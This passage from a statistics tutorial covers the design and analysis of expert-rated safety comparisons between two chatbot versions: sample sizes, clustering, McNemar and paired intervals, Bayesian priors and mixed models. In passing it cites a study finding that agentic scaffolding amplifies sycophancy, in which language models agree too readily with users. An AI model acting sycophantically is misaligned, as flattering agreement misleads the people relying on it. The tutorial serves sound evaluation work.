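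A small true improvement therefore makes non-inferiority much easier to show and equivalence harder. *Practical guide to sample size calculations* (Flight and Julious, 2016) gives an example from a trial of a painkiller for arthritis, with a margin of 2.5 mm on a pain scale and 90% power. If the drugs are equally good, showing non-inferiority takes 338 patients per group and showing equivalence takes 417. If the new drug is better by 0.5 mm, non-inferiority takes 235 and equivalence takes 530.

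Assuming that the new model version is safer than the old one reduces the sample size needed to show that it is no worse by more than the margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives an example in which a standard treatment works in 50% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. Showing non-inferiority takes about 2,100 patients per group if the new treatment is equally good, but only about 1,000 if it works in 52.5% of patients. If an evaluator assumes an improvement that doesn't exist, the study will be underpowered.

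Clustering multiplies these sizes too. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* applies the usual design effect to equivalence designs. In the invented case, the 785 prompts for non-inferiority would become 1,413 prompts in 471 scenarios. Three clinicians would have to make a total of 8,478 ratings, which would take about 424 hours at three minutes each.

If the rater effect is 6 points, even this would not support a claim about clinicians in general. A panel of eleven or fewer raters could not reach 80% power, however many prompts it rated. With twelve raters the study would need more than 13,000 independent prompts, and with 24 raters it would need about 1,500. The 6-point figure is an assumption, but a much smaller effect would still matter when the margin is only 5 points.

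### Do equivalence studies need fewer cases?

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, say that equivalence trials "typically require smaller sample sizes compared to superiority trials". They call this arguably the most important property for an audit, because experts' time is limited. Their audit compared language models with experts at the British Columbia Cancer Registry. Both classified pathology reports by whether the registry should record the tumour, and the experts didn't know how the models had classified each report.

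The statement is wrong as a general rule. An equivalence study needs more cases than a superiority study looking for a difference as large as the equivalence margin, because it has to exclude differences in both directions. In the invented case, detecting a true 5-point improvement takes 778 prompts, while showing equivalence within 5 points takes 1,051, even if the versions are exactly equal. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, explain that the superiority and non-inferiority calculations are symmetrical when the target difference equals the margin. They suggest that superiority trials are sometimes smaller because the researchers chose an optimistic target.

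Gondara and colleagues calculated their sample size with

$$N = 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\right)^2 p(1-p)$$

With a 2-point margin, 98% accuracy and 97.5% power, this gives 1,506 reports. But the formula has $\beta$ where an equivalence formula needs $\beta/2$, so it is really the formula for non-inferiority, and it would give the same answer for a superiority study with a 2-point target. With $\beta/2$ the answer is about 1,730. The practical damage is small, since 1,506 reports still give about 95% power for equivalence under the same assumptions. (The formula also treats the experts and the model as if they had classified different reports, so a paired calculation could give a smaller or larger number.)

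The source cited for the formula is Zhong (2009), *How to Calculate Sample Size in Randomized Controlled Trial?* Zhong recommends one-sided tests for superiority and non-inferiority but a two-sided test for equivalence, and notes that one-sided tests need smaller samples.

The statement can hold. If the true difference is 2 points, proving that a difference exists takes 4,898 prompts, while showing that it lies within 5 points takes 2,177. The equivalence study is smaller only because its question is coarser. Gondara and colleagues wanted to show that the models were as good as the experts, and a non-inferiority test would have been enough for that.

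### Dividing the experts' time

An evaluator with a fixed number of expert hours can spend them on writing prompts, rating more responses, getting more ratings of each response, or training more raters. The variance formula from the previous section shows how much each option would reduce the variance, if the evaluator has rough values for the formula's terms.

Suppose clinicians have 40 hours in total. Training a rater takes one hour, writing and reviewing a prompt takes 20 minutes, and rating a response takes three minutes. Each prompt comes from a separate scenario. Suppose also that the prompt and response variances are both 0.06, and the residual variance is 0.14, which matches how often pairs of the invented clinicians disagreed. The rater variance is 0.0036, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The evaluator averages the ratings instead of taking a majority.

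| Responses per prompt from each version | Ratings of each response | Raters | Prompts | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 85 | 18.3 points |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 58 | 17.9 points |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 58 | 16.3 points |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 53 | 15.3 points |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 44 | 15.8 points |

The second and third designs use the same number of ratings, but rating three different responses once each is better than rating one response three times, because it averages out random variation in the responses as well as inconsistency in the raters. The gain from doubling the panel from three to six outweighs the loss of five prompts, but training twelve people uses too much of the 40 hours. Differences of half a point between designs are too small to matter, given how rough the inputs are.

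With one rating per response, the best number of responses per prompt is about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{time to write a prompt}}{\text{time to rate one pair of responses}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}$$

Here that is $\sqrt{(20/6) \times (0.20/0.06)}$, or 3.3. If suitable prompts already existed and took no time to prepare, one response per prompt would be best. Twelve clinicians could then rate 280 prompts once each, and the minimum detectable difference would fall below 10 points. The longer each prompt takes to prepare, the more ratings it makes sense to collect on it.

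Research on labelling emotions in conversations supports spreading ratings across more items when the items are free. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed number of labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 budgets tested. Each further label on the same item helped less. On one data set, the first additional vote improved predictions of the panel's votes by 0.58 units and the second by 0.22.

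### Simulating the study

The formula works for averages of many prompts. It is less reliable for small studies, and it doesn't cover every analysis. Suppose the clinicians score severity from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), most responses score 1, and the evaluator plans to fit a model for ordered categories. The evaluator can then estimate power by inventing complete data sets:

1. Draw scenarios, prompts and raters at random, giving each scenario its own difficulty and each rater a general harshness and a rater-by-version effect.
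2. Generate a severity for every response, with the new version safer by the amount the study should detect, and convert it into ratings from 1 to 5.
3. Analyse the data exactly as planned, and record whether the result supports the claim.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of successes is the power.

Homan and colleagues used a similar simulator for toxicity ratings on a five-point scale. For each comment, it drew an average and a spread, then individual ratings, counting any beyond the ends of the scale as the lowest or highest score. They suggest modelling only the ratings each model receives when people rate chatbot responses directly. The simulated raters should stay the same from prompt to prompt, as in the work of Pandita and colleagues, or the simulation can overstate power.

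Power estimated by simulation has a margin of error. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used 300 simulated studies to estimate power, defined as the chance that human raters would recover the correct ranking of systems. The estimate was 87% with a sample size of 60 (95% interval 83% to 91%) and 92% with 80 (89% to 95%). The intervals overlap, so 300 simulations are too few to measure the gain from 60 to 80 precisely. Running more would improve the estimate and require only computer time.

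The simulation should also use the same test the evaluator will use on the real data. One version of McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, calculates exact probabilities from the discordant prompts alone. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this version had considerably less power than the ordinary one, so it needs more prompts to reach the same power.

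Rating responses on a severity scale can make a study more powerful. If severity follows a bell curve and "unsafe" means roughly the worst fifth of responses, reducing the scores to safe or unsafe loses about half the information on a shift of the whole curve. But if the new version fixes only the rare dangerous responses, average severity may hardly change, and a simulation that shifts every response would overestimate the study's power.

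### Guesses from a pilot

All these calculations need numbers that nobody knows before the study, and a small pilot estimates them only roughly. If 5 of 20 pilot prompts are discordant, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 9% to 49%.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the discordant share in paired studies, which here is the share of prompts on which only one version gives an unsafe response. With expected unsafe rates of 30% and 15%, this share is at least 15%, and it is at most 36% unless the versions tend to fail on different prompts. Detecting the 15-point difference then requires between 45 and 118 independent prompts. During the study, the evaluator could update this number by counting discordant prompts without looking at which version failed.

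The intraclass correlation is just as uncertain. The evaluator would need 38 scenarios instead of 48 if it were 0.2 rather than 0.4, and 59 if it were 0.6. A pilot large enough to estimate it may take more work than it saves. Qiu's pilot on school mathematics used 2,560 model calls, while a full evaluation used 1,600. Qiu concludes that a pilot is not worth running just to plan one evaluation, but can be if its results are reused across many. When the raters are clinicians, it is more sensible to plan with a cautious value and keep the evaluation's data for the next release.

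### Power calculated after the study

Some papers put the observed difference into the formula and report the result as the study's power. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, found a difference of 12.8 points, 5.72 standard errors from zero, and reported "achieved power" above 0.99. This adds nothing, because for a two-sided 5% test the calculation is essentially

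$$\text{observed power} \approx \Phi(|z| - 1.96)$$

where $z$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The p-value depends on the same $z$. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger one always gives less. Saying that a result was not significant because observed power was low is therefore circular.

The same paper reports that 200 cases per group gave 80% power to detect an effect of at least 0.28 on a standardised scale, which is about 14 percentage points when the rates are near 50%. This figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the difference the study happened to find.

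In the invented evaluation, the assumed true difference and the observed difference are both 15 points. The 44% figure is informative if the evaluator chose 15 points beforehand as an improvement worth detecting, but if the evaluator took the 15 points from the results, the figure adds no information beyond the p-value.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

With a standard error of 8.3 points, an estimate in the invented study must be at least 16 points to be significant. If the true improvement is 15 points, every significant result in the new version's favour overestimates it. These results would average about 22 points, or 1.5 times the true improvement. With 80% power, significant results would overestimate the improvement by only about 12% on average.

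Smaller true differences make this much worse. If the new version were truly 5 points safer, only about 9% of such studies would find a significant difference. Those that did would overstate the true difference about fourfold on average, and about 6% of them would find the old version safer.

This exaggeration can occur even if every study is honest, if developers announce significant improvements and say little about their other results. It can also make the next study too small. An evaluator who planned a repeat around the 22-point estimate would calculate that about 32 independent prompts were enough for 80% power, but if the true improvement were 15 points, the repeat would have only about 43% power.

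### When the required size is out of reach

Few teams can pay for 471 scenarios. *What differences are detected by superiority trials* describes how researchers often start with a small target difference and raise it until they can afford the sample, which can leave the trial too small to detect important differences. Widening a non-inferiority margin for the same reason is worse, because it also makes non-inferiority easier to claim.

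The evaluator should first look for easy ways to gain precision, such as using one prompt per scenario, more raters with fewer ratings each, or a severity score. Narrowing the claim can also help. If 48 scenarios cover four topics, each topic has only 12, but 48 scenarios about suicide can support a claim about suicide. Non-inferiority may be a realistic aim if there is good reason to expect a large improvement. In the invented case, if the new version were truly 15 points safer, the evaluator would need 81 prompts in 27 scenarios to rule out a 5-point loss. The existing 60 prompts had 68% power to do so.

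A study that is still too small to prove a claim can be used to find failures and estimate the difference. Dunn and colleagues argue for emphasizing estimates in trials that don't serve drug approval. They describe two trials of similar HIV treatments. Patients on the new drug did better by 1.8 points in one trial (95% interval −4.7 to 8.3) and by 4.2 points in the other (−2.4 to 10.7). The first was a non-inferiority trial, and its investigators concluded that the new drug was an acceptable alternative, whereas the second was a superiority trial, and its investigators saw no advantage in switching.

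A developer with 60 prompts and two apparently similar versions could do the same. With the invented study's clustering and a quarter of prompts discordant, an estimate of zero would have an interval of about −17 to +17 points. The developer would then have to decide whether to release the new version even though this evaluation could not rule out a 17-point loss of safety.

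## Computing the difference and its interval

In the invented evaluation, the panel judged the old version unsafe on 18 of 60 prompts and the new one on 9, a version difference of −15 percentage points. The four analyses below all give this estimate but with different uncertainty, and only two of them support calling the new version safer.

### Four intervals for the same difference

An evaluator might begin with an interval for each version's unsafe rate. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

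$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. The more familiar formula has the observed rate under the square root. Wilson's has the candidate rate $p$ there instead, which keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. It runs from 20% to 43% for the old version and from 8% to 26% for the new one. These intervals describe each version separately, and the overlap between them doesn't settle whether the versions differ.

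If each version had answered its own set of 60 unrelated prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{60} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{60}} = 0.075$$

or 7.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from −29.7 to −0.3.

In fact both versions answered the same prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the old version was unsafe (12) and $c$ the number on which only the new one was (3). The paired standard error is

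$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{60}\sqrt{15 - \frac{81}{60}} = 0.062$$

or 6.2 points. It is smaller because the two versions tended to fail on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.34 between their verdicts. Without pairing, the evaluator would have needed about 89 prompts per version for the same precision. Miller calls this reduction "free", since it costs no extra prompts or ratings.

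The other two steps, worked out in earlier sections, widen the interval. Allowing for the 20 scenarios raises the standard error to 8.3 points and the multiplier to 2.09. (The small-sample correction makes the standard error 8.5 points and moves each end of the interval out by about half a point.) Also allowing for the three raters, with the assumed rater-by-version variation of 6 points, raises the standard error to 9.2 points.

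| The analysis allows for | Standard error | 95% interval | Safer? | No less safe, with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts, no pairing | 7.5 | −30 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing | 6.2 | −27 to −3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing and scenarios | 8.3 | −32 to +2 | No | Yes |
| Pairing, scenarios and raters | 9.2 | −34 to +4 | No | Yes |

The evaluator therefore can't claim superiority. Non-inferiority holds in every row, provided the evaluator fixed the 5-point margin before seeing the data. An evaluator who had not chosen the analysis in advance could report only the second row and claim superiority.

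The last row is only approximate because it assumes that clinicians' version differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the true standard deviation were more than about 7.4 points, the upper end of the interval would pass +5 and the non-inferiority claim would fail too. A cautious evaluator would publish the 7.4-point threshold with the result, so that readers who expect clinicians to differ by more than that can discount the claim.

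### Tests on the discordant prompts

McNemar's test ignores the 45 prompts on which both versions got the same verdict. If the versions were equally safe and the prompts unrelated, each discordant prompt would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of three or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

$$\frac{1 + 15 + 105 + 455}{2^{15}} = 0.0176$$

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives the exact p-value, 0.035.

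The exact test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but the real rate is usually much lower. With 15 discordant prompts, a split of 12 to 3 gives a p-value of 0.035 and the next possible split, 11 to 4, gives 0.118, so the false-positive rate is 3.5%. With only five discordant prompts, the test can never reach significance, just as sign-flipping can't with five scenarios.

The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the two-sided test, this means subtracting the probability of exactly three heads, 0.014, which leaves 0.021. The adjustment can change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives an example in which doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-reactive airways and one recovered, which gives an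 exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039.

The mid-p test halves a probability, so it isn't mathematically guaranteed to keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%. The same paper therefore calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with 10 to 100 pairs. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5% and averaged 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for the exact test. The ordinary large-sample version's rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

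Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends mid-p for comparing two models on fewer than 100 items. In Arawjo's simulations, the false-positive rate of mid-p averaged 1.9% and reached 7.7% in the worst case. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Arawjo simulated each case only 300 times. With so few simulations, it is not very surprising that the highest of many estimates was 7.7%, even if the true rate in that case was 5%.

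Mid-p is therefore the better default for unrelated prompts. An evaluator who needs a guarantee that the false-positive rate stays below 5% can use an exact unconditional test, which uses all 60 prompts and not just the 15 discordant ones. It has about the same power as mid-p but takes more computation.

None of these tests applies directly to the invented data, because the prompts are related. Flipping the signs of whole scenarios, as described earlier, gave a p-value of 0.14 instead of 0.035. The same method can test a margin. For a 5-point loss, the evaluator subtracts 0.05 from every prompt's difference, so a scenario total of −3 becomes −3.15 and a total of 0 becomes −0.15. If the new version were 5 points worse, each adjusted total would be about as likely to be positive as negative. Of the $2^{20}$ sign patterns for the 20 scenarios, 13,845 favour the new version at least as much as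 the observed pattern does. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.013, below the 0.025 that a non-inferiority claim requires.

This agrees with the clustered interval without assuming a bell curve. It does assume that the adjusted totals are symmetric around zero, which can be only roughly true when the original totals are whole numbers. It also leaves out differences between raters.

### Intervals for small paired samples

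For unrelated prompts, three confidence intervals show how large the difference might be, which a p-value doesn't, and can test it against a margin, which McNemar's test can't. They also avoid the usual formula's weaknesses in small samples.

The statistician Robert Newcombe built an interval for the difference out of the two Wilson intervals. Let the old version's rate be $p_1$ with Wilson limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, let the new version's be $p_2$ with limits $l_2$ and $u_2$, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between the verdicts. The limits for the difference are

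$$\hat D - \sqrt{(p_2-l_2)^2 - 2\phi(p_2-l_2)(u_1-p_1) + (u_1-p_1)^2}$$

$$\hat D + \sqrt{(u_2-p_2)^2 - 2\phi(u_2-p_2)(p_1-l_1) + (p_1-l_1)^2}$$

The lower limit combines how far the new version's rate might be below its observed value with how far the old version's rate might be above its observed value. The term with $\phi$ narrows the interval when the versions fail on the same prompts. An evaluator can calculate this in a spreadsheet.

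Toshiro Tango's interval applies Wilson's idea to the difference itself. It contains every difference $D$ that satisfies

$$|\hat D - D| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q_D - D^2}{n}}$$

where $q_D$ is the share of discordant prompts that would fit the data best if $D$ were the true difference. Finding the limits takes a computer, but the same calculation gives a test of any margin. With $D = 0$ it becomes the large-sample version of McNemar's test, so the interval and that test always agree about superiority.

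Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simpler method, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of prompts, then uses the ordinary paired formula. This moves the estimate slightly towards zero, from −15 to −14.5 points in the invented data.

| Method, treating the 60 prompts as unrelated | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paired formula | −27.1 to −2.9 |
| Newcombe | −27.1 to −2.7 |
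| Tango | −28.0 to −2.6 |
| Bonett and Price | −27.0 to −2.0 |

The intervals are almost the same. Allowing for scenarios moved the upper limit by about 5 points, several times more than any choice in this table did.

The choice of formula matters more when there are few discordant prompts. Suppose only 4 of the 60 were discordant and all 4 favoured the new version. The ordinary formula gives an interval from −13.0 to −0.4 percentage points, which would support a claim of superiority, even though 4 discordant prompts would all favour the same version one time in eight if the two versions were equally safe. Bonett and Price's interval runs from −14.0 to +1.1, which includes zero, and the mid-p value is 0.06.

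### The dispute over the normal formula

Miller advises evaluators to compute ordinary standard errors and multiply them by 1.96. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual results. Miller says the number of questions must be large and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000, but also applies the formula to a fictional comparison on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions.

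Bowyer and colleagues tested how well the formula works with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates at random and generated 200 data sets of each size for every rate, 80,000 in all. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value.

For a single model and 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95% even in very small samples. In the paired comparison, the ordinary interval and the bootstrap did badly with few questions, while the Bayesian intervals did well.

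The Bayesian result was partly guaranteed, because the main simulations drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When the two match, a correctly computed 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, at any sample size. The paired simulation also drew the two models' rates independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so they differed by 33 percentage points on average, a gap that would be rare between two successive versions of a chatbot.

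Bowyer and colleagues report more informative tests in the appendix, where they used other distributions or fixed the true rates. When the two models had the same true rate, the ordinary paired formula and the Bayesian method had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method began to do better as the rates moved apart. This suggests that the ordinary formula is less likely to show an improvement that doesn't exist than to misstate the size of a real one.

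Bowyer and colleagues left Tango's and Newcombe's paired intervals out of their comparison, as well as McNemar's test, so their results don't show that a small paired study needs Bayesian methods. Arawjo filled this gap with simulations of 15 to 100 items, which included some very lopsided cases:

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 78% | 1% | 2.3% | 26% |
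| Paired Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues | 97% | 89% | 2.3% | 24% |
| Newcombe | 98% | 91% | 1.6% | 23% |
| Tango | 97% | 90% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Bonett and Price | 98% | 92% | 1.2% | 20% |

The bootstrap had very poor coverage but an acceptable false-positive rate. Its intervals missed the true difference mostly when there was a real, lopsided difference between the versions. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the intervals covered the true difference 83% of the time with 15 items, 91% with 30 and about 95% with 80.

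Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval because it had the best worst-case coverage of the methods in the table and is quick to compute. Tango's interval seems at least as good for an expert-rated evaluation. Its worst-case coverage was almost the same, and it detected 26% of the simulated differences, compared with 20% for Bonett and Price's. The higher detection rate matters more when every prompt takes hours of clinicians' time.

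Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions the ordinary formula needs, and that it is safer to use methods that work at any sample size. They are right for unrelated prompts, because Tango's interval requires nothing extra. They also criticise intervals based on the t distribution, which were wider than the whole range from 0 to 1 in one of their tests, but that test used very few questions and no pairing. With 20 scenarios, the t multiplier makes the interval only 7% wider than a multiplier of 1.96 would.

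In the invented evaluation, this dispute matters less than accounting for the clustering of prompts by scenario. Neither set of paired simulations included clustered prompts, and a Tango interval that ignores this clustering would be more misleading than the ordinary interval with a clustered standard error.

### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which differences were plausible before the study, and updates it with the data. The updated distribution, the posterior, gives probabilities for the true difference. An evaluator can then make statements such as "there is a 95% probability that the new version is safer", which a p-value doesn't allow.

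The unknowns in the paired model of Bowyer and colleagues are the two versions' rates and the correlation between them. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of these from the prior and calculates how probable each would make the observed two-by-two table. It then resamples the combinations in proportion to those probabilities. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled differences between the rates. According to Arawjo, this method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because few of the 10,000 combinations come close to fitting a larger data set.

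If we treat the prompts as unrelated and use a uniform prior on the four cells of the table, the invented data give a 98.9% probability that the new version is safer. This is too high, for the same reason that the paired interval was too narrow. The probability is 95% if we instead use the estimate of −15 points with its full standard error of 9.2 points, and a prior that treats all differences as equally plausible.

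A flat prior is hard to defend here, because it treats a 60-point improvement as no less plausible than a 5-point one. Suppose that past updates usually changed the unsafe rate by less than 20 points in either direction. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points expresses this, and its effect is easy to calculate:

$$\text{posterior mean} = -15 \times \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 9.2^2} = -8.1$$

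| Prior for the true difference | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the new version is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −15 | −33 to +3 | 95% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 10 points | −8 | −21 to +5 | 88% |

The upper limit in the second row is 5.2 points, just above the margin, so even the non-inferiority claim depends on which prior is used, and neither prior is wrong. When sensible priors lead to different conclusions, the data are too weak to settle the question alone, and the evaluator should report both results.

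The choice of prior matters less in a larger study. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single model that succeeded on either most questions or few, but kept their uniform prior. This mismatch made the intervals too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

Bayesian methods are most useful when the evaluator has relevant earlier data or when the new data have a structure that simple formulas can't handle. A developer who has compared several previous pairs of versions with the same method could base the prior on those results. Choosing a prior after seeing the data, in order to get a favourable probability, is no better than choosing a margin that way.

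### Mixed models

The analyses so far reduce three ratings to one verdict and three prompts to one scenario total. A mixed model instead uses all 360 individual ratings and estimates each source of variation at once. For rater $r$'s judgement of version $v$'s response to prompt $p$ in scenario $s$, it could be

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \alpha + \beta v + S_s + P_p + R_r + W_{pv} + v\,(S'_s + R'_r)$$

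Here $v$ is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, $\beta$ is the average effect of the new version, and the logit of a probability $q$ is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The capital letters are random effects, which means the model treats scenarios, prompts, raters and responses as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies.

$S_s$, $P_p$ and $R_r$ describe how hard the scenario is, how hard the prompt is and how harsh the rater is. They affect both versions equally, so they largely cancel in the comparison. The uncertainty about $\beta$ comes mainly from the terms that differ by version. $S'_s$ lets the difference between versions vary by scenario, and $R'_r$, the rater-by-version effect, lets it vary by rater. $W_{pv}$ is specific to a single response and is shared by the ratings of the three clinicians who read it.

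These terms are easy to omit by mistake, because software will still fit a model with only a general effect for each scenario and rater. Omitting either term usually makes the interval too narrow. If $W_{pv}$ is missing, the model counts three ratings of one response as three separate pieces of evidence about the version. A model without $R'_r$ assumes that all clinicians would see the same improvement, apart from chance.

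The estimate of $\beta$ is on the logit scale, where a fall from 30% to 15% is a change of about −0.9. To express the difference in percentage points, the evaluator uses the fitted model to predict each version's unsafe rate, averaged over many simulated scenarios, prompts and raters. The evaluator then subtracts one rate from the other.

For a balanced study like the invented one, a mixed model should lead to about the same conclusion as the clustered analysis. It is more useful when different raters saw different prompts, some ratings are missing, or scenarios vary in size. It can also show how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary between repeated answers to the same question. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on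 some questions than on others. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, scores differed less between questions and varied more between repeated answers to the same question. In a safety test, the first pattern would be a reason to write more prompts, and the second a reason to collect more responses to each prompt.

Keller and colleagues found in simulations that mixed models gave correct estimates for the wider population of questions. Their narrower intervals depend on assumptions, such as question difficulties following a bell curve. They also had 22 models, which gave far more information about each question's difficulty than two versions can, so the invented evaluation is unlikely to get the same benefit. As Arawjo notes, Keller and colleagues warn that very small benchmarks limit what non-Bayesian methods like this one can do.

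### Hierarchical Bayesian models

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian version of the same approach, with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Their models estimate results for related groups together, so the estimate for a group with little data moves towards the average of the others. They say this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider Miller's methods unreliable.

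Their examples don't really test that claim. In the first, one model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The example they describe as low in data had ten attempts per task, but 11,650 results in total. Unlike Bowyer and colleagues, they also didn't simulate data with a known answer, so the examples can't show whether the intervals have the right coverage.

On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, models tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability predicted the results better than one that didn't. A safety evaluator who collects several responses per prompt may well see the same pattern, with some prompts always producing unsafe responses and many never doing so.

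Two details of Luettgau and colleagues' method would cause problems if an evaluator copied them. To compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they modelled only the number of correct answers on each benchmark, not which questions each model got right. This discards the pairing, and with it the reduction from 7.5 to 6.2 points in the invented data. They also call two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which could easily happen in a tiny study with very wide intervals.

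Their priors need care as well. Several make it probable that the standard deviation between groups is below 0.2 on the logit scale, which is 3 or 4 percentage points for unsafe rates like those in the invented data. This hardly matters with thousands of answers. In their first example, the model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the data outweighed the prior. If an evaluator used that prior for the rater-by-version effect, it would give a standard deviation of 6 points odds of about 1 in 2,000. Data from three clinicians could not outweigh it, so the prior would lead the analysis to report that raters hardly differ.

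Evaluators also need to check that the software has found the posterior. It takes thousands of random samples in several separate runs, called chains. Luettgau and colleagues advise comparing the chains with a statistic called $\hat R$, which should be close to 1, and checking that the software warns of almost no "divergences". They also recommend simulating data from the prior alone, before fitting anything, to see whether it implies absurd results. In the invented case, this would show how far apart three clinicians could plausibly be under the prior.

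### Why three raters are too few

Three raters are too few to measure a rater-by-version effect, even with a mixed model. Even if the 6-point standard deviation among clinicians A, B and C contained no other error, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among clinicians in general would run from about 3 to 38 points.

The observed standard deviation of 6 points includes other errors, since disagreements over individual responses would produce about 5 points of spread by chance. Subtracting that variance leaves $6^2 - 5^2 = 11$, or a standard deviation of only 3.3 points for the rater-by-version effect. If the three clinicians had happened to agree a little more closely, the estimate would have been zero.

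Software often estimates the rater standard deviation as exactly zero in this situation, and some programs then warn of a "singular fit". If the true value were 6 points, about a third of studies like this one would still estimate it as zero. The analysis would then assume that every clinician saw the same improvement, and the interval would leave out variation between raters.

The evaluator could instead take the value from an earlier study with more raters, or assume a range of values and show how the interval changes, as with the limit of 7.4 points above. A Bayesian prior serves the same purpose if it is based on real evidence about raters. *LearnLM* (2024), which evaluated a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, is an example of the kind of study that could supply this evidence. Each expert assessed each system several times, and the team used hierarchical Bayesian regressions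 to avoid treating those repeated assessments as independent.

### Severity scores and preferences

If clinicians score severity from 1 to 5, the simplest analysis is to average their scores for each response, subtract the old version's average from the new one's on every prompt, and apply the clustered formula to those differences. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 scores and unrelated items, ordinary t intervals covered the true difference 94.7% of the time on average, but only 74% in the worst case. Computing the t interval on a logit-transformed scale raised the worst-case coverage to 89%.

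Averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not match the difference in harm. A model for ordered categories avoids this. It estimates the odds of a score above each cut-off, such as 1 or 4, and can include the same random effects as the model for unsafe verdicts. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on rating language models in ordered categories, recommends these long-established regression models and calls Miller's approach statistically correct but "very myopic". The usual form assumes that the update changes the odds by the same factor at every cut-off. That assumption is wrong if the update removes only the most dangerous responses. The evaluator should then let the effect differ between cut-offs or report the share of responses above each one.

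When clinicians choose the safer of two responses, each prompt is a win for the new version, a win for the old one or a tie. The analysis is like McNemar's test, with wins in place of discordant prompts, and it must account for scenarios and raters in the same way. However, a version can win most comparisons by being slightly safer on prompts where both responses were acceptable, so the share of wins can't be converted into a difference in unsafe rates or compared with a 5-point margin.

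## Overlapping intervals and other misreadings

Charts of evaluation results usually give each version's unsafe rate its own error bar. In the invented evaluation, the 95% intervals run from 20% to 43% for the old version and from 8% to 26% for the new one. These intervals overlap, but the difference would be significant at the 5% level if the 60 prompts were unrelated. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.035, and even a test that ignored the pairing would give 0.045. Many readers would conclude from the overlap alone that the versions don't differ significantly.

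### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

Let $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$ be the standard errors of the two unsafe rates. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its estimate, so two intervals are separate only if the difference is larger than

$$1.96\,(\text{SE}_1 + \text{SE}_2)$$

For rates from two unrelated sets of prompts, a significance test requires only

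$$1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

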